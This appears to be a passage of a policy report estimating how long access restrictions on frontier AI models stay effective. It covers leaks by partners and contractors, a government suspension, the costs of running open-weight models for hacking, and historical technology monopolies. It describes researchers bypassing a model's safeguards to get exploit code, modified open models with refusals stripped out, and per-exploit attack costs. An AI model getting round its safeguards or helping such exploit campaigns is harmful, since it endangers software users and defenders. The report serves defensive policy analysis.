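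Since November, organisations have been able to apply for Mythos 5.2 through Anthropic's expanded verification programmes for security and for the life sciences. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Claude's business customers can also use the model without joining the security programme, through Claude Security, a product that scans code for flaws. A scanner probably offers fewer opportunities for misuse than direct access to the model, but the list of vetted organisations no longer covers everyone who benefits from Mythos.

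### A leak through a contractor

When a partner uses a restricted model on the developer's service, the developer can see the traffic and close the account. But it doesn't control the partner's employees, passwords or contractors, or what happens to the model's output. By June, Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and a thief who obtained a list of the unrepaired ones would not need Mythos to find them.

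In the first reported leak of access, an unauthorised group got into Mythos Preview in April on the day Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*. Fortune, citing Bloomberg, reports that one member worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group guessed the model's location from information about Anthropic's past practices that hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training start-up. It was still using the model two weeks later, though not for cyberattacks.

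Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a supplier's systems, and said it had found no evidence that its core systems were affected. If Bloomberg's account is right, the restriction failed to keep this group out on the first day, and the failure required no mistake by any of the roughly 50 partners.

### The chance that at least one partner leaks

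The formula for the chance that at least one developer publishes its weights also applies to partners leaking access. If each partner has an independent 1 per cent chance of leaking access in a year, the chance of at least one leak is 9.6 per cent for ten partners, 39.5 per cent for fifty and 86.6 per cent for two hundred. Such a leak lets an outsider use the model but doesn't give them the weights, and the developer can cut off that access once it notices.

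The same assumption gives a 43 per cent chance of at least one leak in the 143 days before Z.ai published GLM-5.3, if all 150 new partners started on 2 June. Anthropic had about 50 partners for the first 56 days and would have had about 200 for the remaining 87, a total of about 55 partner-years.

The partners' risks are unlikely to be independent, because they share suppliers, software and sometimes contractors. If each partner's own risk stays the same, these shared weaknesses make leaks less frequent but expose more partners when one happens. Suppose all fifty partners depend on the same contractor, which has a 1 per cent chance of a leak, and face no other risk. Each partner's own risk is still 1 per cent, but the chance of any leak is also 1 per cent, compared with 39.5 per cent if the risks were independent, and that leak would expose all fifty partners at once.

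Other links between partners make leaks more likely. An attacker who gets into one partner may learn how to get into the next, and an attacker choosing among two hundred targets will look for the weakest. The developer's own suppliers are also possible sources of leaks. If fifty independent partners each had a 1 per cent chance of a leak a year, the chance of a leak on any given day would be about one in 700. The first reported leak came on launch day. A single case can't establish a rate, but it suggests that 1 per cent is too low or that partners are only part of the risk.

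A reasonable guess is that a capability shared with a few hundred organisations has a 50 to 80 per cent chance of being used without permission before an equivalent model is published. Most such leaks would probably be small, and would matter much less than publication.

### The order of June 2026

A government can also withdraw access that a developer wants to give, as the US Commerce Department did when it barred foreigners from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order arrived on 12 June, three days after the models launched. It covered foreigners both inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, and the letter conveying it gave no details of the security concern.

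Anthropic shut out all users because it couldn't check their nationality. Businesses that had built Fable into their own products faced a similar problem, and the law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advised companies to consider whether they needed controls to address it.

The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, which also sells access to Claude. The researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that this revealed no ability specific to Mythos. In the company's tests, weaker models, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and every model it tried could write the same code. Anthropic had a commercial interest in getting the order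 lifted, but if its assessment is right, any ability the order withheld was already available in models that attackers could download.

The US government let a group of US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services the next day, 19 days after the shutdown. *Fable's Return and Fallout* (DeepLearning.AI) says that the cloud services followed soon after. Anthropic had added a classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases, but the classifier also interrupts harmless programming work more often than before. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the US government had meanwhile asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

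The shutdown shows that a developer can withdraw a closed model quickly, but not selectively if it doesn't know who its users are. Defenders lost Mythos 5 along with everyone else. Anthropic said its other models were unaffected, so defenders who already had Mythos Preview should have kept it. Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2 four days into the suspension. When Fable returned, Anthropic was still negotiating with the government over access to Mythos 5 for the rest of its Glasswing partners, including those abroad.

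## What running a published model still costs

Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 for free, and anyone who downloads them avoids the cost of training. But running a model takes memory, specialised chips called accelerators, electricity and some skill, and a difficult task may take many attempts. These requirements determine who can use a capability after its developer loses control of it.

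### How much memory a model needs

To run a model at a useful speed, all its weights have to fit in the memory of the accelerators. A model with *N* parameters stored at *b* bits each takes up

*M* = *Nb* / 8

bytes. NVIDIA gives the size of Moonshot's Kimi K3 as 2.8 trillion parameters. At four bits each, they take up 1.4 terabytes. An accelerator with 80 gigabytes of memory holds about an eighteenth of that, so the model needs at least eighteen.

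The published files are larger than the calculation suggests. Hyperstack, a company that rents out accelerators, measured them at 1,560.94 gigabytes, which raises the minimum to 20 accelerators. *I researched the practical GPU specs for Kimi-K3*, a user's post on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, explains that the files store some weights at 4 bits and others at 16.

Reports of GLM-5.3's size conflict, partly because Z.ai released two models with similar names. GLM-5.3 has about 753 billion parameters, according to the data behind its model card, *GLM-5.3*. The figure of 320 billion is for a smaller model, *GLM-5.3-Flash*. SemiAnalysis traces a third figure, 744 billion, to Z.ai's headline number for the model family. Nearly all of GLM-5.3's weights are stored at eight bits, so the files total about 755 gigabytes.

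| Model | Bits per parameter | Size of weights | 80-gigabyte accelerators needed for the weights alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3, by the formula | 4 | 1,400 GB | 18 |
| Kimi K3, as published | 4 and 16 | 1,561 GB | 20 |
| GLM-5.3, as published | Almost all 8 | 755 GB | 10 |
| GLM-5.3, compressed | 4 | 377 GB | 5 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 8 | 321 GB | 5 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash, compressed | 4 | 161 GB | 3 |

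These models need little computation for their size because each uses only a small part of its weights at a time. Kimi K3 has 896 sets of weights, called experts, in each of its main layers and uses 16 of them for each token. It therefore uses only about 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters per token. But the next token may need different experts, so all of them have to stay in memory. Saving computation but not memory suits a company with thousands of customers much better than a person with one computer.

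A model also needs working memory for the text it is handling. The *GLM-5.3* guide for vLLM, a program for running models, recommends eight Nvidia H200 accelerators with 141 gigabytes each. Together they hold 1,128 gigabytes, which leaves about 373 for working memory. For the model's full limit of a million tokens, the guide recommends eight larger accelerators with 1,440 gigabytes in total. An attacker who asks short questions needs less memory, but a long attack produces a lot of text that has to stay in working memory.

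Someone without enough accelerators can keep part of a model in a computer's ordinary memory, but the model then runs much more slowly. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens for each attempt at its 32-step simulated attack. A machine that processed ten tokens a second would take 116 days to process that many.

### Setting up and paying for a machine

Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights on 27 July 2026, as promised. According to Spheron's *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud* (2026), the model card recommends 64 or more accelerators, but *Kimi-K3 on 16× H200 141GB*, a user's post on Hugging Face, describes a working set-up on sixteen. One of the two programs the user tried failed because of a memory bug, and most official instructions were written for newer chips. By contrast, vLLM's guide to running GLM-5.3 on the recommended hardware involves only a few commands. Running a published model takes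 the skills of a competent systems engineer, but not the ability to train a model.

Attackers don't need much skill to get past the safeguards either. Kumari reports that several developers released altered versions of GLM-5.3 within days of its launch. In Anthropic's tests, such changes cut refusals from more than 90 per cent to 2 or 3 per cent on two of three sets of harmful requests, while the model's general scientific ability stayed about the same.

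Renting the machine costs more than most individuals would pay for long. According to *Kimi K3*, an article by the rental company Vast.ai, eight of Nvidia's B300 accelerators can run the model. At the late-2026 price of $7.19 an hour each, they cost about $1,380 a day, or $41,000 for 30 days. Buying makes sense only for prolonged use. If each accelerator cost $40,000, eight would cost as much as 230 days of renting, not counting the server.

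Electricity adds little to the cost. If the machine draws 10 kilowatts and power costs 15 cents a kilowatt-hour, the bill is $36 a day, less than 3 per cent of the rent. Supplying the power is harder than paying for it, because an ordinary wall socket can't deliver 10 kilowatts.

### Paying by the token

Most users avoid all this by sending requests to a company that already runs the model. The company spreads the cost of its machines over many customers and charges each only for the tokens they use. At advertised prices, an attempt at AISI's simulated attack with GLM-5.2 costs about $46, so one day's rent on eight B300s would pay for 30 attempts. Anyone who rents the chips for a day and makes fewer attempts than that is paying extra for privacy, although GLM-5.2 would also run on cheaper chips.

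AISI also compared the cost of narrow hacking tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 a task, compared with $15.17 for Opus 4.6, and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28, compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5. Tasks that both models always solve are probably the easier ones, so the savings may not carry over to harder tasks. AISI ran the open-weight models through other companies, so actual bills could differ from the advertised prices.

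In Anthropic's eight-hour trial with GLM-5.3-Flash, a finished exploit cost $20.40 in fees and took 20 minutes of a researcher's attention, according to Kumari. Tom's Hardware estimates that $20.40 would pay for 100 to 300 million tokens, about one to three attempts at AISI's simulated attack. Featherless, a company that hosts open models, charges $0.15 per million tokens read and $0.50 per million written for the Flash model (*GLM-5.3-Flash*, 2026), and $1.40 and $4.40 for the full model (*GLM-5.3*). The full model is roughly nine times as expensive, so the same amount of text would have cost about $180.

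The $20.40 bought one success, and failures cost money too. If an attempt costs *c* and succeeds with probability *p*, the average cost of a success is

*c* / *p*

and the number of attempts needed for a 95 per cent chance of at least one success is

*n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*)

Kimi K3 completed AISI's simulated attack once in ten attempts. If that is its true success rate and each attempt costs $46, as it did for GLM-5.2, a success would cost $460 on average. An attacker who wanted to be 95 per cent sure of at least one success would need to budget for 29 attempts, or $1,334. Harder work costs more. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox security fixes into working exploits for roughly $1,000 each.

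The formula assumes that the attempts are independent. In practice, a model may fail at the same step every time, in which case more attempts don't help. Failed attempts on a real network may also alert the people defending it, which can end the attacker's operation. But an attacker who looks for flaws in an offline copy of the software can fail thousands of times without anyone noticing.

### What a hosting company can see and refuse

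A company that hosts the model for customers receives their requests, so it can log them, refuse some and close accounts. But other hosts may answer the requests that one company refuses, and an attacker can look for a host that checks less.

Z.ai's licence gives it some control over the largest hosts. IntuitionLabs reports that any company offering GLM-5.3 as a service must go through a Z.ai security review if it and its affiliates have taken more than $10 billion in revenue over any 12 months. That would cover the biggest cloud companies but not the many smaller hosts. GLM-5.3-Flash, which built the $20.40 exploit, has the standard MIT licence, which includes no such condition.

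Customers who rent bare accelerators install the model themselves, and they can choose an altered version that rarely refuses. The rental company knows who is paying and how long the machines run, but unlike a model host, it doesn't handle the requests sent to the model. It can still shut the machines down, but it may have no reason to until a victim or the police contact it.

An attacker who owns the hardware can run the model without anyone else seeing the requests. Travis Lanham, of the security company Armadin, described this in Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* as operating "with zero visibility to any provider or defender". That is true of preparing an attack, but the attack still has to reach its target, where defenders may detect it.

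Few attackers need this much secrecy. An intelligence service that has found an unknown flaw would not want a foreign company to have a record of it. A group under sanctions may be unable to rent openly, and a long operation could fail if a host closed the account. Other attackers can rent under a false name or use somebody else's account. Axios notes that hackers already buy stolen access keys from one another, and the owner of a stolen key is billed for its use.

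### How quickly running costs fall

In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough for consumer graphics cards match the performance of frontier models within a year. GLM-5.3 is far too large for such a card. A card with 32 gigabytes of memory can hold at most 64 billion parameters at four bits each, so a model that fits on it would have to match GLM-5.3's performance with about a twelfth of the parameters.

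If Epoch's finding held for hacking, a model as capable as Mythos Preview would run on a home computer by April 2027, about seven months after Z.ai published GLM-5.3. There are reasons to expect a longer wait. The finding is about general performance, and small models distilled from large ones tend to lose more on hard tests than on easy ones. A long attack also needs working memory, and a single graphics card has little to spare. The finding is also more than a year old, and the largest open models have grown much larger since.

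Prices for hosted models are falling too. If they fall 3.2-fold a year, the rate given in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, a $46 attempt would cost about $14 after a year. Z.ai claims a much sharper drop for GLM-5.3-Flash. It says the model, at a discounted price of $0.045 a task, reaches a level of general ability that used to cost about ten times as much.

An outside test broadly supports this. Semgrep's *GLM-5.3 delivers Opus 4.8-level cybersecurity results at a fraction of the cost* found that GLM-5.3 detected software flaws about as well as Opus 4.8 for roughly a seventh of the price. Semgrep, which sells security software, was still investigating how much the model's results varied. The lower price may also reflect less computation, a lower profit for the seller, or both, and only the reduced computation would help an attacker who owns the hardware.

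Chip controls may raise the cost of training Chinese models more than the cost of running them. Z.ai says it served GLM-5.3-Flash on tens of thousands of Chinese accelerators at a cost per token comparable to mainstream Nvidia chips. Z.ai has an interest in saying so, but if it is right, a shortage of American chips need not make its models expensive to run.

### Ability that users pay for every time

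A developer can make a model more capable by training it further, or a user can get more out of it by running it longer on each task and having it make more attempts. The developer pays for the training once, and people who download the weights don't pay for it. Users pay for the extra computation, called inference compute, on every task. The philosopher Toby Ord argues that capability gained through inference compute stays expensive. If he is right, publishing a model's weights gives away less than it seems to, because users still have to pay for much of the capability themselves.

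In Z.ai's results on ExploitGym, giving GLM-5.3 six hours instead of two raised its success rate only from 12.1 to 15 per cent. If every attempt had used all its time, the longer limit would have tripled the computation and produced about a quarter more successes, making each success 2.4 times as expensive.

Epoch AI's consumer-hardware finding is evidence on the other side. Far smaller models soon match the performance of the best closed model, so the price of a fixed ability doesn't stay high for long. How long cost limits access to a particular ability depends on how much more computation it needs than earlier ones and how fast prices fall. Suppose a new kind of attack takes ten times as many tokens as an old one. The new attack would become as cheap as the old one is now in two years if prices fall 3.2-fold a year, or in one year if they fall tenfold.

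Ord's argument is therefore strongest in the first months after a capability appears, which is when an access restriction matters most. Over the 143 days between Mythos Preview's announcement and GLM-5.3's publication, a 3.2-fold annual decline would have cut prices by only about a third. But a price of about $1,000 an exploit would not deter an attacker who expected to steal more than that, though it would put off someone who was merely curious.

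### Who the cost stops

The table multiplies AISI's prices for a single attempt, without discounts or price cuts.

| Attempts | Opus 4.5 or 4.6 | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $85 | $46 | $1.19 |
| 100 | $8,500 | $4,600 | $119 |
| 10,000 | $850,000 | $460,000 | $11,900 |
| 1 million | $85 million | $46 million | $1.19 million |

Almost anyone could pay for one attempt, and a small criminal group could pay for a hundred. At GLM-5.2's price, an attacker would need substantial funds or good reason to expect a profit to make 10,000 attempts. DeepSeek V4-Pro is cheap enough for a very large campaign, but it didn't get as far into the network, so a successful attack could cost more than the price suggests.

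A large campaign also takes people's time. If each of 10,000 exploits needed the 20 minutes of attention that Anthropic's researcher gave to one, they would take 3,333 hours, or about two years of full-time work. Somebody also has to choose the targets and use the access. Jason Baker, of the security company GuidePoint, told Axios in June that the skill needed to greatly scale up attacks with AI had "not caught up with the desire to do so". He added that much of the AI-written malware seen in real attacks wasn't very good. GLM-5.3 came out two months later and needs less guidance, so the shortage of skill may not protect potential victims for long.

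States and well-funded criminals can rent or buy what they need as soon as someone publishes the weights, so running costs are no reason to lengthen the estimated window for them. The same is true of individuals willing to use a hosting company, though its filters may stop some of them. For an individual who will only run the model privately at home, Epoch's finding suggests adding about seven months after publication, and probably more for long attacks.

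## How long past technological monopolies lasted

The lags measured so far come from a few years of competition in one industry. Older monopolies offer separate evidence of how long exclusive control lasts and how accurately informed people can predict its end. The American monopoly on the atomic bomb is especially useful because officials and scientists recorded their forecasts before the Soviet Union tested its own bomb, and most of those forecasts were wrong.

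### Forecasts of the Soviet bomb

The United States tested its first atomic bomb on 16 July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own on 29 August 1949, so the American monopoly lasted 4.1 years. Gordin points out in *How Long Until Armageddon?* that the monopoly's length should have been fairly easy to forecast, since the Americans had only one rival and already knew how to build the weapon.

Some of the earliest forecasts of when the Soviets would have an atomic bomb were the closest. In September 1944 Vannevar Bush and James Conant, two leaders of American wartime research, wrote that the Soviets could have one in three or four years, according to the US Department of Energy's *First Steps Toward International Control*. They took nearly five. In June 1945 scientists on the bomb project wrote in a secret warning, *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945), that other nations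 might need three or four years after the first demonstration to overcome the American head start, and eight or ten to draw even. The Soviet test came four years and 23 days after Hiroshima. The chemist Irving Langmuir, who had visited the Soviet Union, also thought three years possible, according to Time's *World War III Preview*.

General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, expected a much longer monopoly. In the spring of 1945 he predicted 20 years. In November he told the Senate Special Committee on Atomic Energy (1945) that a country working in complete secrecy would need 15 to 20 years, probably 20. With a great deal of help from American, British and Swiss industry, the country might need only 5 to 7. He agreed with the chairman that these figures were guesses, and added that 20 years might become 40 or 50. War on the Rocks reports that in June 1948 he was still saying the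 Soviets would need at least a decade, even if the United States had sent them complete blueprints on the day Japan surrendered.

Scientists could be just as wrong. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb, wrote in April 1948 that the Soviets would not have one "for a long time to come". He later called this a bad guess.

The CIA's forecasts got worse as its analysts did more work. Steury (2005), in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, traces them from October 1946, when the analysts expected a Soviet bomb between 1950 and 1953. By the summer of 1948, the agency's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* gave mid-1950 as the earliest "remotely possible" date and mid-1953 as the most probable. The analysts repeated this estimate five days before the Soviet test, and they gave mid-1953 again about three weeks after the test, three days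 before President Truman announced it. Burr, in *Intelligence and the Detection of the First Soviet Nuclear Test, September 1949*, attributes this to the analysts' limited involvement in scientific intelligence work.

| Forecaster and date | Years forecast | Years it took |
|---|---|---|
| Bush and Conant, September 1944 | 3 to 4 | 4.9 |
| Franck and colleagues, June 1945 | 3 to 4 after the first demonstration | 4.1 |
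| Leo Szilard, physicist, October 1945 | 6 | 3.9 |
| Groves, November 1945, for a country working in secret | 15 to 20 | 3.8 |
| Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, physicists, 1946 | 5 | About 3.5 |
| CIA analysts, October 1946 | 3 to 7 | 2.8 |
| CIA analysts, July 1948 | 5 | 1.2 |
| CIA analysts, 24 August 1949 | 3.9 | 5 days |

Both columns count from the date of each forecast, except for Franck and colleagues' forecast. Groves's forecast and the CIA's July 1948 forecast were both four to five times too long.

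### Why insiders expected a longer monopoly

Gordin finds that people with more access to secret information tended to predict that the American atomic monopoly would last longer. Groves knew that a trust he had helped set up controlled 97 per cent of the world's known uranium. He had also consulted the industrialists who built his plants. One of them thought the Soviets would need at least ten years to build a uranium enrichment plant, including five to develop the barrier that separates the two kinds of uranium.

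In Gordin's account, the uranium shortage and the ruined state of Soviet industry slowed the project more than the physics did. But Groves wrongly assumed that the Soviet economy would work under normal conditions. Stalin put the bomb ahead of the needs of an impoverished population and took heavy industry from central and eastern Europe. Groves also seems to have ignored Soviet spying, although he knew more about it than the other forecasters did.

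The CIA's analysts had evidence that could have corrected their forecast. Steury describes a chemical works at Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, that was shipping 30 tons of very pure calcium a month in early 1947. The whole United States made 3 to 5 tons a year. Only a nuclear programme could use so much calcium of that purity, and it was enough to produce up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month. The analysts decided that the Soviets could not have enough ore to make that much uranium, because pre-war geological surveys showed too little. The Soviets were already mining usable deposits in the Urals.

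Franck and colleagues had avoided this mistake in 1945 by reasoning that the Soviet Union, which covered a fifth of the world's land, would probably find uranium somewhere. An AI forecast that relies on a single bottleneck, such as a shortage of advanced chips, could fail as the CIA's did.

Many forecasters also didn't specify whether "having the bomb" meant a working reactor, a first test or a stockpile. Gordin found that people who said "five years" in 1945 were still saying "five years" in 1947 and 1949.

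### Spies, captured experts and proof that it worked

Soviet spies sent home perhaps 10,000 typewritten pages on the American and British atomic bomb projects (Ord 2022, *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*). Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the Manhattan Project, supplied a sketch of the American bomb with its components and important dimensions, according to the historian David Holloway, as cited by Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995). Ord reports that historians often estimate that this spying saved the Soviets one to two years. One of them, Richard Rhodes, estimates two years, mainly because the Soviets learned in March 1943 that a reactor could make plutonium for a bomb, which they would otherwise have learned in August 1945.

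The Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov also estimated that spying saved one or two years at most, in an interview that appears in Salon's *The spy who changed everything* (2017). He stressed that Soviet scientists still had to work everything out and make the reactors, plutonium and explosives themselves. History Today's *Catching Fuchs* cites an estimate that Fuchs alone saved them six months to two years. If these figures are right, the monopoly would have lasted about five to six years without spying, and the forecasts by Szilard and by Bethe and Seitz would have been nearly correct.

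The value of captured German experts is harder to measure. Steury describes a team under Nikolaus Riehl that refined uranium near Moscow, while others worked on separating isotopes and making heavy water, which some reactors need. The Soviets also found uranium in Germany, which Igor Kurchatov, the head of the Soviet project, said brought his first plutonium reactor forward by about a year. That year can't be added to the time saved by spying, because a design and uranium are each of little use without the other.

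The bombing of Hiroshima showed everyone that an atomic bomb could work. The Americans had pursued several ways of enriching uranium at once because they didn't know which would succeed, and Ord puts enrichment at about 60 per cent of the project's budget. A follower could choose a route that had already worked, and according to The New York Review of Books, Kurchatov decided to follow the American one. Groves told the senators that choosing between routes probably mattered less now that people knew the Americans had succeeded. Steury calls the advantage of this knowledge incalculable, and nobody appears to have estimated how many months it saved.

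Knowing that an atomic bomb was possible did not make building one quick. Gordin notes that no country has built one faster than the Manhattan Project, which took three and a half years. AI developers likewise learn from a rival's release that a capability is possible, but they may need far less time to build it themselves.

### The slow spread after 1949

Ord dates Britain's first atomic bomb to 1952, France's to 1960 and China's to 1964. Fifteen years after the first American test, only four countries had the weapon. The gap between the United States and the Soviet Union was shorter for the more powerful hydrogen bomb. The United States tested one in 1952 and the Soviet Union in 1953 or 1955, depending on how much of a weapon's energy must come from fusion for it to count as a hydrogen bomb.

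It therefore took one determined state 4.1 years to match the United States, and other countries remained shut out for much longer. Each new nuclear power had to build its own plants or get help from a state that already had them. A foreign state that secretly stole a model's weights could similarly end an AI restriction for itself alone, but the history of nuclear weapons has no equivalent to publishing the weights.

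### Knowledge that people carry

The spread was slow partly because some of what a weapons designer knows is tacit. As Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* explains, tacit knowledge has not been put into words and perhaps cannot be. People therefore pass it on mainly by working together, while explicit knowledge can be written in words or symbols and copied.

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argue that designing nuclear weapons depends heavily on tacit knowledge. They suggest that if designers stopped work and trained no successors, the weapons would in a qualified sense become "uninvented". Anyone who wanted them again would have to do something closer to reinventing them than to copying them.

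The Manhattan Project supports their view of how much skill the work required. The Independent reports that the physicist Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join the new laboratory at Los Alamos because designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory eventually needed several thousand staff, many of whom worked on engineering problems the physicists had underestimated. Groves told the senators that the plutonium works at Hanford had over 10,000 subcontractors. He thought at least half of them needed special know-how, some of which took American industry more than 18 months to acquire.

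Groves used this evidence to argue that the monopoly would last a long time, but Soviet engineers acquired the skills they needed in about four years, with some German help. Building a bomb also takes more than tacit knowledge. Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* lists other requirements, including enriched uranium or plutonium, money, and institutions able to manage a huge construction project.

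Training a frontier AI model also takes tacit skill, and a follower that starts from scratch has to hire people who have it or learn by making mistakes. Someone who downloads a finished model needs very little of it, because the weights hold the results of the developers' skill in a form that a computer can copy exactly. In MacKenzie and Spinardi's terms, copying a model is therefore easier than reinventing it.

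### Cotton mills and porcelain

Britain tried to keep its textile industry at home by law. In 1719 it banned skilled workers from emigrating to practise their trades, and in the 1770s and 1780s it banned exports of cotton machinery and tools. Richard Arkwright opened his water-powered cotton mill at Cromford in 1771. A merchant near Düsseldorf had copied it by the mid-1780s. In 1789 Samuel Slater, who had served an apprenticeship with one of Arkwright's partners, sailed for the United States. By the end of 1790 he had similar machines running in Pawtucket, Rhode Island, 19 years after Cromford opened.

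Slater brought his memory and skills but no drawings, so the machinery ban could not stop him. Officials enforcing the emigration ban had no practical way to tell a mill manager from any other passenger. Britain lifted the emigration ban in 1824 and the last of the machinery ban in 1843, more than half a century after Slater's mill opened. The length of a legal restriction is therefore a poor guide to how long it keeps a technology exclusive.

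Chinese potters made hard, white porcelain for about a thousand years before anyone in Europe could, though few Europeans were trying for most of that time. Serious attempts began in Florence in the 1570s, and about 130 years passed before one succeeded. In 1708 experimenters working for the ruler of Saxony made hard porcelain using local clay, and the Meissen factory opened two years later. Saxony guarded the recipe closely but kept it from its neighbours for only 11 years. By 1719 a rival factory in Vienna was producing porcelain with the help of workers it had hired from Meissen.

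### Jet engines and chip-making machines

Some modern monopolies have lasted even though anyone can examine the product. Today's best jet engines are an example, though early ones were much easier to copy. Britain sold Rolls-Royce engines to the Soviet Union in the 1940s, and Soviet engineers copied them for the MiG-15 fighter. The turbine blades in today's best engines work in gas hotter than the melting point of the metal, and manufacturers grow many of them as single crystals with fine cooling passages inside. A rival can buy an engine and cut up a blade without learning how to make thousands of them reliably. China's C919 airliner entered service in 2023 with engines from an American-French company.

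Even fewer companies sell machines for extreme ultraviolet lithography, which prints the finest patterns on advanced chips. The Dutch company ASML shipped its first machines to chipmakers in 2010, and at the end of 2025 no other company sold them, although Chinese engineers were working on a prototype. Each machine depends on specialised suppliers, such as the German company Zeiss, which makes the mirrors. The Dutch government has refused to let ASML sell these machines to China.

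In both industries, having the product is not enough to learn how to make another. Lacking that knowledge is less of a barrier with AI models, because anyone who can copy a model's weights can reproduce the model without knowing how to train it.

### Software

Controls on software have a worse record. In the 1990s the US government classed strong encryption as a munition, and companies had to weaken the versions they exported. In 1995 a French researcher broke the 40-bit encryption in the export version of the Netscape browser in eight days, using spare computers. Strong encryption was already available abroad. The American programmer Phil Zimmermann had released PGP, a program for encrypting email, in 1991, and copies soon left the country over the internet. The government kept the main controls until January 2000. The controls may still have affected people who used the encryption that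 came with their browser.

OpenAI voluntarily delayed the full release of GPT-2, a language model it announced on 14 February 2019. The company worried that people would use the model to produce deceptive text, so at first it published only a small version. It released larger versions in stages and the full model on 5 November, 264 days after the announcement. Two graduates of Brown University published their own version of the full model on 22 August, after 189 days. They estimated the computing cost at about $50,000.

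OpenAI described GPT-3 in May 2020, and a public equivalent took much longer to appear. Several companies built comparable models within two years but did not release the weights. In May 2022, 23 months after GPT-3, Meta offered its equivalent, OPT-175B, to researchers who applied for access. BLOOM, a downloadable model of similar size, followed in July. Ben Cottier's 2022 study of how GPT-3-like models spread attributes the delay mainly to the cost of computing power, and secondly to a shortage of people with the right engineering skills.

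GPT-3 took longer to match than GPT-2 because it cost far more to train, and perhaps because fewer organisations then saw a reason to pay for it. More companies compete now, and most lags measured in 2026 are between four and ten months.

### Which monopolies last

| Technology | First equivalent elsewhere | Length of monopoly |
|---|---|---|
| Porcelain, China over Europe | Saxony, 1708 | About 1,000 years |
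| Porcelain, Saxony within Europe | Vienna, 1719 | 11 years |
| Water-powered cotton spinning | Germany, by the mid-1780s; United States, 1790 | Under 15 years; 19 years |
| Atomic bomb | Soviet Union, 1949 | 4.1 years |
| Hydrogen bomb | Soviet Union, 1953 or 1955 | 1 to 3 years |
| Extreme ultraviolet lithography | None on sale by the end of 2025 | At least 15 years |
| Strong encryption | Copies of PGP abroad from 1991 | Almost none |
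| GPT-2, full version | Replica, August 2019 | 6 months |
| GPT-3 | OPT-175B, May 2022 | 23 months |

An average of these figures would mean little because the cases are not a random sample. Historians tend to write about secrets that lasted or ended dramatically. Trade secrets lost within weeks rarely appear in histories, and outsiders may not know about secrets that are still intact. The lithography monopoly has not ended, so its length so far is only a minimum. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, warn that even the well-documented early nuclear period is to some extent a single observation, which one large shock could have changed. The cases are more useful for identifying what makes a monopoly last.

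Controlling scarce materials helps prolong a monopoly, but less than the owners expect. Ord writes that the United States and Britain controlled about 90 per cent of the world's high-grade uranium ore by the end of the war, which seriously hampered the Soviets. But low-grade ore was too common for this control to last. Advanced chips are the nearest equivalent in AI. Access to them limits who can train a frontier model, but copying a finished model requires only storage and a network connection.

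Most competitors cannot afford to build large plants. Ord estimates that spending on the Manhattan Project peaked at 0.4 per cent of American output, which today would be about $120 billion a year. That is more than a thousand times what GPT-4 reportedly cost to train, though a competitor trying to match GPT-4 would also have to pay for staff and failed experiments. A cheaper method can make a large plant unnecessary. The wartime projects gave up on using centrifuges to enrich uranium, but small teams made them work after the war, and Ord says centrifuges were about 50 times as efficient as the other methods. The cost of training AI models has been falling quickly for similar reasons.

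How long a monopoly lasts may depend most on the number of motivated rivals. The Soviet Union was the only country that could realistically challenge the American bomb monopoly in the 1940s, and it ended that monopoly after four years. AI has many more challengers. Zaidi and Dafoe note that private companies do most of the work in AI, that much of the technology is public, and that entering the field costs less than it did for nuclear technology. A developer that is behind in AI may also want to give its model away to win customers, a motive no nuclear power had for sharing the bomb.

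Finished weights are easier to spread than bombs, jet engines or lithography machines in all these respects, and in the tacit skill required. GPT-2 and GPT-3 are therefore the closest precedents for a restricted model, and their lags of 6 to 23 months are a better check than anything from the nuclear age. Most of the lags measured in 2026 are near or below 6 months.

The nuclear forecasts are still a good guide to how wrong an estimate can be. If a forecaster expected a restriction to last eight months and was as wrong as Groves, in the same direction, it would actually last about two months. With an error like Bush and Conant's, it would last 10 to 13. Errors in AI forecasts should usually be smaller, because forecasters can check their methods against earlier lags, whereas in 1945 there was no earlier atomic monopoly to learn from.

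## What the time buys, and what it costs

A forecast of when a restriction will end is most useful to someone who also knows how long the defences will take. In the 2025 essay *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner calls the time available an "adaptation buffer". It starts when people can clearly foresee what attackers will soon be able to do with AI and ends when the capability is widely available.

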